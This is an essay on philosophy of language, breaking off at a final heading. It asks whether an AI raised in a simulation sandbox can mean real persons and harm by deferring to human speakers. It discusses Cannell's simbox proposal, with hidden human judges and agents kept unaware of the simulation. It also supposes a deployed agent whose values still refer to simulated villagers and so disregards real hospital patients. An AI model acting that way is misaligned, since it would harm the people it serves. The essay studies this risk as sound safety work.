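# Can an AI raised in simulation refer to the real world by deferring to human speakers?

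## The problem and the proposed solution

Reference is the relation between a word and the things it is about. "Tree" refers to trees, and "Churchill" refers to Churchill. Since the 1970s, most philosophers of language have come to accept that reference depends partly on what the speaker has encountered and whom they learned the word from, as well as on what is in the speaker's head. This rarely matters in practice for people, who all grow up in one world. It could matter a great deal for a simulation-raised agent, which is an AI that perceived, learned and acquired its first motives in a computer-generated world. Everything such an agent has encountered is simulated, so its words, and perhaps its values, may be about simulated things. One proposed solution is for the agent to defer to human speakers, much as people defer to each other for words they only half understand.

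Suppose an agent grows up in a simulated village. It learns the word "person" as villagers walk by, and "harm" when a villager falls into a fire or loses the winter's food to thieves. It also comes to care, or at least to act as if it cares, and its designers watch it pull villagers out of fires for years of simulated time. Then they connect it to cameras and robot arms in a real hospital. The agent still says it wants to keep persons from harm. What do "person" and "harm" refer to when it says this?

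Perhaps the agent's word "person" applies to the patients. But the agent learned the word among the villagers, and if the word is true only of things of the villagers' kind, then the patients aren't persons in the agent's sense, just as a good waxwork isn't a person in ours. This might make no difference for a long time, since patients look and sound much as villagers did. The trouble would come if the agent worked out what villagers are, realized that patients are something else, and concluded that the hospital contains nobody it could harm. Its values wouldn't have changed, its reasoning would contain no mistake, and its conclusion would be true given what its words meant.

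### What fixes the reference of a word

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, supplied most of the tools for thinking about this case. He started from the standard logical notion of a word's *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Extension isn't the whole of meaning. If all creatures with hearts have kidneys and all creatures with kidneys have hearts, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. Extension is also an idealization, since a set has sharp edges and most words have borderline cases. But it is the part of meaning that matters in the hospital, because the designers want to know whether the patients are in the extension of the agent's word "person".

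Putnam's best-known thought experiment is meant to show that what is in a speaker's mind doesn't settle what their words refer to, which would mean that we can't answer the question just by examining the agent's concepts. In the thought experiment, a distant planet called Twin Earth matches Earth in nearly every respect, and even has English speakers. But the liquid in its lakes and rain, which tastes like water and quenches thirst, isn't H2O. It has a different and very complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, a man on Earth named Oscar and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth had the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs about what each called "water". Yet Oscar's word was true of H2O and his twin's was true of XYZ, so the difference must have come from something outside their heads.

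Putnam explains how the surrounding liquid becomes part of the meaning of "water" by describing how people teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The liquid in the glass serves as a sample, and the word is true of anything that is the same liquid as the sample. Nobody in the room has to know what makes two liquids the same, and finding out may take an indefinite amount of scientific research. The definition presupposes that the glass contains the stuff that speakers normally call water. If it contains gin, the teacher didn't intend the definition to stand.

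In the village, the samples for "person" were villagers, who were normal samples by local standards, unlike the glass of gin. If "person" works the way "water" does, the agent's word is true of anything of the same kind as those villagers, even if the agent doesn't know what kind that is.

In Putnam's second example, what a word refers to depends on other speakers. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Nothing in his mind could account for the difference, and the explanation needn't involve samples he had met, since he couldn't have sorted them. Returning to the example in *Brains in a vat*, Putnam (1981) says that ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell the trees apart, so reference is fixed socially, not individually. If he lived on a planet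 where the community had swapped the two words, his "elm" would refer to beeches, even if his mind were exactly the same.

*Semantic externalism* is the general view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. When those facts include how other people use the word, the view is usually called *social externalism*. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now," which slightly overstates the agreement. John Searle, for example, held that people who discover that water is H2O can still use "water" for anything with the familiar watery properties. If the agent's word "person" worked like that, it could apply to both villagers and patients, and the problem in the hospital would be much smaller. Some words probably escape the problem in roughly this way. David Chalmers calls words whose reference doesn't vary with the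 speaker's surroundings *semantically neutral*. But it would be rash to assume that every word on which an agent's good behavior depends is semantically neutral.

### The brain in the vat

The brain in a vat is a closer philosophical model than Twin Earth, because Twin Earth has real liquid on it, while a simulated village has no real villagers. In the story, a computer keeps a human brain supplied with nerve signals so that everything seems normal to it. Teachers had long used the story to raise doubts about whether we know anything of the outside world, but Putnam used it to ask about reference. In his version, all sentient beings are brains in the vat and always have been, and the machinery came about by cosmic accident, so nobody designed it. He asked whether the word "tree" refers to trees when one of these brains thinks "there is a tree in front of me".

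Putnam says no. He argues this by ruling out the things that might have tied the word to trees. Resemblance isn't enough. An ant crawling over sand may trace a line that looks just like Winston Churchill, but the ant hasn't drawn Churchill, whom it has never seen and didn't intend to draw. Similarly, a mental image indistinguishable from an image of a tree isn't necessarily an image of a tree.

Skill with words isn't enough for reference either. Putnam imagines a machine that converses beautifully by typewriter about the scenery of New England but has no sense organs and can act only by typing. It couldn't recognize an apple if one were in front of it, and two such machines could chat with each other forever even if the rest of the world disappeared. People differ from the machine because they can go from experience to language (seeing an apple and saying so) and from language to action (deciding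 to buy apples and then buying some). The brains in the vat have these connections too, which is why Putnam thinks it absurd to deny that they are conscious and intelligent. But their connections run from computer signals to words and from words back to computer signals, with no tree involved at any stage.

So what does "tree" refer to in the vat, if it refers to anything? Putnam gives three candidates and doesn't choose between them:

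- trees in the image, meaning the tree-like parts of the brain's own experience;
- the electronic impulses that cause those experiences;
- the features of the computer program that are responsible for the impulses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* favors the program features as what the brain's word "tree" refers to, because they recur and regularly cause the experiences that prompt the brain to use the word. They therefore do for the brain roughly what trees do for us. In the village, the corresponding candidates for "person" are the villagers as they appear to the agent, the signals that reach its inputs, and the part of the program that generates villagers, none of which is a patient in the real hospital.

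On all three candidates, the brain's belief that there is a tree in front of it is true, provided that the machinery is producing the right experience, because the belief is about the brain's own environment. This makes the problem hard to catch by testing. An agent in the village has no false beliefs about persons to correct. It applies the word "person" properly, argues sensibly about it and rescues the right figures from the fire. Its designers can't tell from anything it does in the simulation whether its concern will extend to anyone outside.

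The agent differs from Putnam's brains in several ways, though, and a defender of simulation might put weight on each of them.

Whoever designed the village had met real people and modeled the villagers on them, so a causal chain connects real people to the agent's word "person". Putnam deliberately removed any such chain from the vat, but he also doubted that chains like this are enough for reference. He grants that the programmers of the typewriter machine have seen apples, but thinks so weak a connection can hardly suffice, because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if every apple ceased to exist. He also describes people on a treeless planet who find a picture of a tree, dropped from a passing spaceship. For them the picture represents only some strange object, he says, although he allows that one might argue the point. If Putnam is right, modeling the villagers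 on real people doesn't make the agent's word "person" refer to us.

The agent also leaves the simulation, which Putnam's brains never do. In a footnote, Putnam concedes that a brain that will later encounter trees might already refer to them, under a description such as "the things I will refer to as 'trees'" at some later time. But an agent with no idea that it will ever leave has no reason to mean this by an ordinary word. Entering the real world probably doesn't immediately change what its words refer to, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the reverse case, in which a lifelong English speaker whose brain was recently put in a vat still refers to trees, because the old connections still determine what the words mean. By the same reasoning, an agent that has just left the simulation still refers to whatever it referred to before.

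A last difference is more hopeful. Putnam points out that his brains, which share a hallucination, really do communicate. Each is wrong about the other's body but right that the other exists. If the village's inhabitants include other AI agents with minds, then some of what the agent calls "persons" may be real minds, and a word that groups things by their having minds could also apply to hospital patients. Again, the agent's behavior in the village can't show whether its word groups things that way or by something that villagers share and patients lack.

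### Raising an AI in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* contains a detailed plan for raising AIs in this way. A "simbox" is a simulation sandbox, a closed world for testing how a given AI design turns out. Cannell argues that people no longer test nuclear weapons in the open when a simulation will do, and that a powerful AI is probably more dangerous than a nuclear weapon. He expects such AIs to have general learning machinery, as brains do, and to get their character from the world they grow up in, so their designers should choose that world carefully.

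The simplest simbox would be a text adventure that a language model runs. The most elaborate would be a complete fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Agents grow up there, cooperate, compete and try to survive. They don't know they are in a simulation, and the designers keep even the concept of a computer from them. Human judges watch from outside and score how far each agent acts as the others would want. The agents never see these scores, so they can't learn to act just to raise them. In the final test, the most successful agent gains enormous power and must choose between giving up its own life to resurrect and permanently empower all the others, and keeping the world for itself.

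Cannell also sketches how an agent might come to choose well. It starts with a selfish drive he calls empowerment, which is roughly the drive to have as much influence as possible over what it will later observe. To get on in a society, it must learn to predict the others, so it builds a model of what they want. The designers then arrange for that model to determine the agent's own goals. To do this, they have to find the model among billions of learned connections, which is difficult. Cannell suggests using a crude built-in circuit whose activity roughly tracks that of the learned model, so that the correlation between the two guides the wiring. He believes evolution used this method first. By the end of its development, an agent raised in a simbox wants what the other inhabitants of the simbox want.

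Under the main plan, that agent would not go on to work in a hospital. In *Do we have a plan for the first critical try problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that reality won't match the simulation, and a defender of the proposal replies that training a large agent in simulation and then deploying it "isn't the proposal". The simulations test general designs. Once a design has been shown to work, engineers use it to train new agents in the real world, carrying over mostly the architecture and not the memories or the trained model. Cannell's estimate that the whole scheme adds about one training run outside the simulation is consistent with this. An agent trained from scratch among real people learns "person" from them, so the problem of reference doesn't arise.

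The problem arises only when learned concepts or motives are carried over, which the essay allows for. Cannell would permit "full transfer", which is exactly the hospital case, for agents whose strategic value is high enough relative to their risk. He adds that reusing what a network has already learned might make the last training run even cheaper. He also suggests taking from a simulation-raised agent the circuit that models other agents' wants, trimming it, and building it into later agents as the crude circuit that guides the wiring. This last kind of reuse looks the least worrying of the three, because the transplanted circuit only has to locate its counterpart in the new agent. If the new agent grows up among real people, that counterpart is a model of real people.

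The defender on LessWrong briefly considers an AI that gets out of its simulation, and thinks it pretty unlikely that a system powerful enough to worry about would fail to update on all the new evidence. That is probably true, but updating its beliefs need not change what its goals refer to. An agent can learn everything about hospitals, patients and the computer that ran its village, and revise every belief accordingly, while "person" in its goals still means what it meant before, so it might know what the patients are without caring about them.

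### The deference argument

In ordinary life, the two kinds of outside fact that Putnam identified almost never conflict. The people who taught Oscar the word "water" lived beside the same lakes as he did, so his samples and his teachers gave him the same liquid. For an agent raised in simulation, the two can conflict, because its samples are all simulated but its teachers may be real humans. Cannell suggests that humans might enter the simulated world as avatars to guide the first agents' training, and other designs could use a text channel or recorded human writing. An *outside speaker* is any real human whose words reach the agent by such a route. When an outside speaker says "harm", the word refers to real harm, whatever is on the agent's screen.

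The proposed solution is to have the agent hold its words as Putnam held "elm". It would use "harm" to refer to whatever its human teachers refer to by it, which is called *semantic deference*. People already do this. Tyler Burge's example is a patient who wrongly believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh but is still talking about arthritis. In Saul Kripke's account of names, as Ostertag (2025) summarizes it, a speaker refers to Nixon because a historical chain links the speaker's use of the name to the occasion on which Nixon received it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition to AI. They use it against the argument that a language model's words can't refer because the model only receives strings of symbols, though they don't claim to have a decisive argument that the words do refer. A simulation-raised agent is in some ways a harder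 case. A language model that learns only from text has little besides other people's words to go on, while the agent also has a childhood of vivid experience that could make the same words refer to something else.

A *value word*, such as "person", "harm", "help" or "consent", is a word for something the agent is meant to care about or avoid.

1. The agent learned its value words from human speakers.
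2. Whoever learns a word in this way refers by it to what the community refers to.
3. The community's value words refer to real things.
4. The agent's motives aim at what its value words refer to.
5. So the agent's motives aim at real things.

The first three premises together imply that the agent's value words refer to real things, and the fourth connects those words to the agent's motives. The argument is valid, but any one premise could be false while the other three are true.

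The first is partly a matter of engineering. Cannell gives human avatars a small role at the start of training, and an agent that met a few of them and then lived among simulated characters may have learned most of its words from the characters. The third looks safest, at least if "the community" means human beings rather than the simulated characters. It is less secure for "harm" than for "elm", because a botanist can settle what counts as an elm, and nobody has quite the same authority over what counts as harm.

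The second premise is the most important philosophically, and Putnam's own examples seem to support opposite conclusions about it. He can't recognize an elm, but he refers to elms through other people. Yet he says the typewriter machine doesn't refer to apples through its programmers, partly because it can't recognize one. An agent raised in simulation is like Putnam in having senses, a body of sorts and teachers it talks with. But like the machine, it has never been in contact with any of the things its teachers' words are about, whereas Putnam had seen many trees.

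As for the fourth, nothing in Cannell's sketch makes an agent's goals depend on its vocabulary. The goals come from a circuit that learned to predict the simulation's other inhabitants, and that circuit could exist before anyone taught the agent the word "person". Such an agent might mean exactly what its teachers mean by "harm", discuss harm to hospital patients without error, and still want what it wanted in the village, which was for the villagers to be all right.

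## How speakers refer to things they cannot identify

The second premise of the deference argument is that whoever learns a word from human speakers uses it to refer to what those speakers refer to. Something like this must be true of people, since most of us talk about gold, arthritis and dead emperors without being able to identify any of them. We do it by *reference borrowing*, which means acquiring a word's reference from the speakers we learned it from. Philosophers disagree about what borrowing requires. Some think the borrower must be willing, roughly, to mean what other speakers mean. Others think it is enough to have picked up the word from them in the ordinary way. The disagreement matters more for AI than for people, because people nearly always meet both conditions and an AI might well meet only one.

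### Gold

Someone who buys a wedding ring usually wants it to be gold but can't tell gold from a good imitation. Putnam uses this example to explain how such a person can still mean gold by "gold". He compares a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others of selling them, and others of telling whether something is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold has to learn the word, but hardly anyone has to learn the tests, because a speaker in doubt "can rely on a special subclass of speakers". Putnam calls this arrangement the *division of linguistic labor*. On his account, only the community taken as a whole has the tests and the conditions for counting as gold, whereas philosophers had expected to find them in each speaker's head.

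Putnam adds that philosophers have thought of words too much as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone, when many are more like steamships, which need a crew. Some words, such as "chair", involve no division of labor, and others acquire one, as "water" did. Before chemistry, nobody had special knowledge of water, but now a few speakers can tell it from liquids that merely resemble it, and the rest rely on them. Putnam conjectures that every linguistic community has some words of this kind, and he thinks an average speaker who learns one learns nothing that fixes its extension.

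If "harm" is such a word, the agent can mean real harm without being able to tell it from simulated harm, provided that other members of its community can tell them apart. But it isn't clear whether the ring buyer relies on experts to tell her if a particular ring is gold or to make her word "gold" refer to gold. *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* defends the first, more modest reading, on which the labor isn't linguistic. On its reconstruction of Putnam's theory of samples, a speaker with gold in her surroundings refers to gold if she intends the word to apply to anything that shares the underlying structure of the typical examples there. She fixes the extension herself as she acquires the word, and the jeweler only helps her apply it.

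The paper offers this as a sufficient condition for referring to gold, not a necessary one, so speakers who have never been near any gold may still refer to it some other way. If the condition were necessary, the agent would have a problem, because its typical examples of persons are all villagers, and experts could at most help it tell villagers from things that look like villagers.

### Arthritis in the thigh

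*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. He knows, for example, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also tells his doctor that he thinks it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it can't be in his thigh. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong.

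Burge then changes one thing about the story, so that doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the patient's thigh. The patient's life, physically described, is the same up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. He has the same diseases and pains, has heard the same sounds from other people, and is just as ready to say that he has arthritis in his thigh.

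In the last stage, Burge concludes that the patient in the altered story has no beliefs about arthritis, including the belief that he has it in his thigh. The word he learned doesn't mean arthritis, nor do any of his other words, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. When he says he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he is talking about the broader group of ailments, and what he says is true. So the original patient's belief is false and this patient's is true, although nothing inside them differs.

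On Twin Earth the stuff in the lakes was different, whereas Burge holds the diseases fixed and varies only how other people use a word. His conclusion covers thoughts as well as words, since the patient fears something different in each story. If he is right, two agents could have identical networks, grow up in identical villages and hear identical sentences, but have different thoughts about harm because their teachers came from communities that use "harm" differently.

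The argument isn't a proof, and Burge never meant it as one, as Sawyer (2003) points out in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*. A critic can insist that the patient had his own concept all along, which covered the ailment in his thigh in both stories. But the critic must then reinterpret many ordinary reports of what people think, because people have slightly wrong ideas about all sorts of things. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss tried a less demanding reply, that perhaps the doctors in the altered story simply have a different theory of the same disease, as ours would if they discovered that arthritis can affect ligaments. Sawyer answers that Burge stipulated otherwise. In a real case, we may be unable to tell whether two communities disagree about a disease or use a word differently, but that is a limit on our knowledge, and cases like Burge's surely do occur.

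Sawyer also discusses a later example of Burge's, which may matter more for a very capable agent. A man who uses the word "sofa" correctly begins to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious artifacts, and that everyone is wrong to think they are for sitting on. He proposes sensible ways to test his theory. He knows English and may know everything the experts know, but his belief is still about sofas, and it is false. In a parallel story, the sofa-like objects around him really are art or religious artifacts and would typically collapse under a person's weight, so his belief is about something else, and it is true. The example doesn't isolate the role of other people's usage as neatly as the arthritis case does, because the objects change too. But it suggests that speakers depend on their surroundings for what they mean even when they aren't ignorant of anything, and so an agent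 wouldn't stop talking about the same thing as its teachers just by becoming cleverer than they are.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, explains how speakers can refer to things they have never been near, starting with names. Parents name a baby and mention the child to their friends, other people pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone at the far end of such a chain, who hears of Richard Feynman in the marketplace, may know only that Feynman is some famous physicist, be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, and have forgotten who mentioned him. He still refers to Feynman, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

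Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel could say only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the view Kripke rejects, these people have been talking about Schmidt whenever they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they have obviously been talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

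The Gödel case lends some support to the deference argument. The agent's beliefs about persons may fit villagers much better than they fit us, just as people's beliefs about Gödel fit Schmidt in the story, but its word "person" could still refer to us. The comparison is imperfect because the agent has dealt with villagers all its life, whereas hardly anyone who talks about Gödel has met Schmidt.

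Kripke extends the account to words for kinds of thing. Speakers pass on "gold" as they pass on a name, so people who have seen little or no gold can still use the word, and a historical chain determines what they refer to. The agent needs to refer in this way, without samples. But Kripke also remarks that a blind man who uses "light" for the same phenomenon as we do seems to have lost a great deal, perhaps enough for us to say that he has a different concept. Similarly, an agent connected to real harm only by a chain might refer to harm but lack most of what makes it matter to people who have suffered it.

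What a speaker refers to with a name depends on the actual chain of people who passed the name on, not on what the speaker believes about that chain. Kripke imagines a man who heard the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but later wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy and has never heard of any orators. The man still refers to the orator. Likewise, an agent needn't know who taught it a word, and it can't change the word's reference just by being wrong about the teacher.

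A causal connection isn't enough by itself. Kripke says that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark doesn't use it to refer to the emperor, although his use of the name comes from the emperor's. He suggests that the learner must intend, when learning the name, to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Philosophers have argued about this intention since. Kripke thought he had given only a better picture of reference, not a full theory. He mentions children who say "Santa Claus", whose use of the name traces back to a historical saint but who probably don't refer to him.

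The chain account has become the usual starting point, but it is disputed even for names. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, defends it against Jessica Pepp and other followers of the philosopher Keith Donnellan, who reject the idea that a name refers by tracing back to its introduction. Bianchi has asked whether the speaker's mind plays any role in determining what a name refers to, and contrasts a psychological model of language with a social one. *Reference and Knowledge of Reference* describes the arguments for chains as supporting the social model, on which the whole linguistic community determines a name's reference, rather than individual users. There is a slight tension between this model and the requirement that every learner have a particular intention.

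### Believing people and meaning what they mean

Semantic deference is easy to confuse with believing what other people say. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch, who are critical of semantic deference, distinguish the two in *Reference Without Deference*. They write that someone who defers *epistemically* gives high credence to what the experts say about arthritis, but that this by itself has no bearing on what anyone's word "arthritis" refers to.

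Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, gives examples of epistemic and semantic deference. Someone who tracks deer by following a silent hunter wherever she turns defers to her epistemically, without using language. Someone who says that the White House faces a subpoena, with only a hazy idea of what a subpoena is, defers semantically. Listeners judge the remark true or false according to what lawyers mean by "subpoena", whatever the speaker had in mind.

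A patient may defer to one person about what is true and to others about what a word means. Thuns describes a patient whose doctor correctly diagnoses her arthritis but has many false ideas about the disease. She believes the diagnosis because he made it, so she defers to him epistemically. But when she tells her friends that she has arthritis, she means the condition that the medical community calls by that name, so she defers semantically to that community and not to her doctor.

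Thuns discusses a case that counts against her borrowing the doctor's personal meaning. A teacher tells a boy named Alf that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. (A synecdoche is a figure of speech that uses a part to stand for the whole, as in "all hands on deck".) The teacher wrongly uses the word for a broader class of figures. A linguist then tells Alf that Cicero used very few synecdoches, and Alf accepts this. The most natural description is that Alf and the linguist were both talking about synecdoches and Alf was wrong. If Alf had borrowed the teacher's private meaning, his original claim would have been about the broader class, the linguist would have missed the point, and Alf would never have changed his mind. Similarly, an agent whose first human trainer had strange ideas about harm needn't be stuck with that trainer's meaning if it defers to the wider human use of the word.

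Semantic deference wouldn't make the agent's judgments correct. An agent could mean by "harm" exactly what people mean by it and still be convinced that people are badly mistaken about what is harmful, like someone who trusts a guru over every doctor about arthritis. Conversely, an agent could believe nearly everything its trainers told it while its word "harm" was about simulated villagers. It would then mistake their true reports about hospital patients for information about the villagers. The deference argument needs semantic deference to establish what the agent's words are about, but designers who also want the agent to have sound opinions need a good deal of epistemic deference as well.

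Whom speakers defer to also varies. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, think it depends on the word. For "arthritis", speakers accept the definition that medical experts give. For "game" there is no such definition, as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued, and people defer to how the community uses the word. For "water" they ultimately defer to the nature of the stuff itself. De Brabanter and Leclercq treat this as provisional deference to today's scientists, and beyond them to the future scientists who will settle what water is. Sometimes people don't defer at all, as when two parents argue about whether their son is a geek, each relying on a private understanding of the word and neither willing to give way.

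The philosopher François Recanati held that a word is empty unless someone understands it without deferring to others. A standard example is a sect whose members all believe that John Lennon was "alpha-enlightened", though no one, including the guru, knows what that would be. Thuns rejects Recanati's condition and replies that there can be nothing wrong with circles of mutual deference, as when several scientists studying one disease each rely on the others. This dispute hardly matters for an agent that defers to human speakers about ordinary harm, because plenty of people can recognize harm themselves. It would matter more if the speakers the agent learned from had all learned the word from one another inside the simulation.

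### Can people refer without deferring?

Cappelen and Deutsch argue that this deference plays no part in how words get their reference. They object because they accept that reference passes along chains of speakers, and that people can talk about the same thing while disagreeing about nearly everything. If speakers don't need any particular belief about Gödel to refer to him, they ask, why should speakers need a particular attitude toward experts or their community?

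Before giving counterexamples, they ask who the experts are meant to be. Many of the people who know most about arthritis speak Mandarin and have never heard the English word, so it is hard to see how they could determine what it means. A linguist who knows all about the word may know nothing about the disease. The remaining candidates are English-speaking doctors, but even the best of them might use "arthritis" carelessly and prefer some Latin term in their work. The defender of expert deference probably wants experts who use the word correctly. But then the word must already have a correct use, which their expertise doesn't explain.

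Most of their counterexamples are ordinary people with odd opinions. Some defer to religious gurus, who they think are the real authorities on arthritis. Others identify the doctors correctly but misunderstand what deferring is, and think, for instance, that it is enough to say "yes" to whatever a doctor says. Others understand all this but refuse to defer, because they regard experts as part of a repressive social machine. All of these people can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis.

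Some words have no experts. Nobody is an expert on tallness, for example, but people can still discuss who is tall. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have used the word. He and Deutsch add that people could talk about COVID before anyone knew how to recognize every case, which counts against Putnam's idea that somebody in the community must know how to test whether a word applies.

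Alfred the anarchist is their example against Kripke's milder requirement, that a speaker intend to keep a name's reference. Alfred asks a neighbor about the noise at night and learns that the neighbors have a new baby, Alpha. He has read *Naming and Necessity*, objects to deferring to anybody, and has trained himself never to intend to use a name the way the person he heard it from does. When he then complains that Alpha screams too much, he is surely complaining about the baby. In a companion example, a character loosely based on Noam Chomsky never intends to refer to the same thing as anyone else, because he thinks the notion of reference is incoherent, but he too talks about the same things as the rest of us.

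Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Kripke's aardvark example shows less than he thought. Even if a new intention to rename something can break a chain, it doesn't follow that keeping the chain intact requires an intention. They also doubt that deliberate renaming explains every real change of reference. The reference of "Madagascar", for example, changed through a misunderstanding.

These examples seem to show that speakers don't need an explicit intention *about reference*. A small child has no theory of reference but still borrows names. The examples less clearly show that speakers can do without a thinner kind of deference. Thuns takes the default attitude to be a disposition, which shows when people let others correct their use of words. Suppose someone tells Alfred that the baby's name is Alma and that Alpha is the neighbors' dog. If he says "oh, I meant Alma", he was deferring in this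 thin sense, whatever his political views. If he says he will keep calling the baby Alpha, he begins to look like the man with the aardvark. Alfred also hears the baby's screams through the wall, and because of this other connection he may not depend on the borrowed name at all.

Cappelen and Deutsch anticipate this kind of reply. They say that whatever behavior someone proposes as the mark of real deference, Alfred will refuse to engage in it and still manage to refer. But they offer this as a conjecture, and its plausibility depends on which behavior he gives up. A speaker who would never accept correction from anyone about any word is harder to imagine as a normal participant in a language than one who merely holds peculiar views about experts.

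Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Cappelen and Deutsch's chapter. De Brabanter and Leclercq defend the opposite position, that semantic externalism is a consequence of semantic deference. They think Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction because he wanted all along to use "arthritis" in the standard medical sense. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Burge's argument doesn't use such a wish. Burge simply stipulates that the word means something else in the altered story. His text gives them some support, since he remarks that the patient could have dropped dead right after telling the doctor his fear. In that case, the argument doesn't depend on the patient ever accepting the correction, though he might still have been disposed to accept it.

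Cappelen and Deutsch claim that Putnam in 1975 and Burge in 1979 never mention deference, and that later philosophers read it into them. This historical claim is stronger than they need. Thuns agrees that the word is missing from Putnam's paper but thinks the idea is obviously there. Cappelen and Deutsch take Putnam to be saying only that we rely on others to find out whether something is gold. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that other speakers' use of such words *depends* on a "structured cooperation" with those who know the tests. When Putnam returned to elms and beeches in 1981, he did use the word, writing that "you and I both defer to experts". Even there, he doesn't say that a speaker who refused to defer would fail to refer to elms, so the passage doesn't settle whether reference requires deference.

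### An attitude or a history

Premise 2 could therefore be true for different reasons, and what an agent's designers must do depends on which reason is correct. If borrowing requires deference, the designers have to make the agent intend to use "harm" as human speakers do, or at least be disposed to let those speakers correct it. They would also have to establish that the agent has this intention or disposition, and people already dispute whether language models have intentions of the relevant kind. On this view, an agent with a perfect education could still fail to refer to real harm because it had privately given the word its own meaning.

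If belonging to a causal practice is enough, the agent's attitude matters much less and its history matters much more. Designers would examine where each word came from and how its use changed along the way. An agent that did not care about human opinion could still refer to real harm, just as Alfred refers to Alpha. The worry would be a case like the aardvark, where the agent takes a word it learned from people and uses it to name something in the village.

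Cappelen and Deutsch give an example that also counts against the idea that designers could skip the history and instruct the agent, when it leaves the simulation, to mean by "harm" whatever humans mean by it. Suppose Bob misuses the English word "dog" to mean cat, and Max resolves to mean by "dog" whatever Bob means. When Max then says "I own a dog", he has said that he owns a dog, not a cat, despite his intention and even if Bob knows far more about cats and dogs than Max does. So deferring to someone isn't sufficient for sharing that person's meaning.

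Whether the example applies to the agent depends on which community's use of "harm" counts as normal. If the human use does, the agent is unlike Bob, because it would be deferring to normal use and Bob departs from it. But if the characters and agents in the village have been talking to each other for years, and their word "harm" refers to what happens in the village, then by their standards the human visitor is Bob. The agent could still come to mean what we mean. An English person who moves to America eventually uses "chips" for what the English call crisps, but that happens by talking with Americans about food, and deciding on the plane to use the word as Americans do wouldn't be enough. On this view, what the agent refers to on leaving the simulation depends largely on which community it learned to talk with.

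## Who teaches the agent its words

The deference argument begins with the premise that the agent learned its value words from human speakers. Nobody has to check this for a child, who has no one else to learn from. But the designers of a simulated village can choose whether the agent learns from people, machines that imitate people, or characters who speak a language no human has ever spoken. The agent might not be able to tell which they chose.

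### Where the villagers get their words

Suppose the agent first hears "harm" when a neighbor says that a barn fire has done a lot of harm. Whether the agent learned the word from a human speaker depends on who or what produced the neighbor's remark.

If the neighbor is an avatar, a person typed or spoke its words, and that person learned "harm" from other people in the usual way. A text channel could also connect the agent to a person, without an avatar. Messages might appear on a tablet in the village square, and the agent could write back. In both cases the chain is short, and the person at the other end can answer questions and correct mistakes.

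The neighbor might instead be a character whose lines come from a language model. The model learned "harm" from human writing, much of it by people who had seen or suffered harm, so a chain leads back to real harm. It is less clear whether the chain passes through the model. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the word traces back to what the word refers to, and they leave that question open. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that language models don't belong to our speech communities but their words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible. The agent's ability to refer may not depend on either answer. People learn names from books, which aren't members of any community, so a model could perhaps pass a word on without being a speaker.

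A scripted character recites lines that a human author wrote. If the author wrote in English, "barn" and "harm" have their ordinary English meanings in those lines, as they would in a novel, even though the barn fire they describe is fictional. But the character can't answer questions the author didn't foresee, and it can't notice when the agent has misunderstood.

In a world with an invented language, the neighbor says that the fire has done a lot of "vosk". If the designers coined "vosk" as a translation of "harm", one might argue that it inherited the English word's reference. If the agents made up the language among themselves, the word doesn't come from any human speaker, and its only connection with real harm is that the designers modeled the village's fires on real ones.

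In the table below, a chain is live if new information about real things can still pass along it and change what the agent hears, and frozen otherwise.

| Who speaks to the agent | Does a chain lead back to real things? | Live or frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, through avatars | Yes | Live while the visits last |
| Humans, through a text channel | Yes | Live while the channel is open |
| Characters whose lines come from a language model | Probably, through the text the model learned from | Frozen when training ended, unless the model can look things up |
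| Scripted characters | Yes, through the author | Frozen when the author finished the script |
| Speakers of an invented language | Only if the designers coined the words as translations | Frozen at best |

Most projects would probably mix these, as Cannell's does. The premise could still hold, because speakers who borrow a word can pass it on. A handful of human teachers could in principle supply the words for a whole village, including agents that arrive long after the last avatar has left. But the reference can shift along the way, as it did with "Madagascar". If speakers meet only villagers and talk about nothing else for generations, the reference of "person" seems likely to shift sooner or later, and nobody in the village would be able to notice.

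### Putnam's machine and the people who built it

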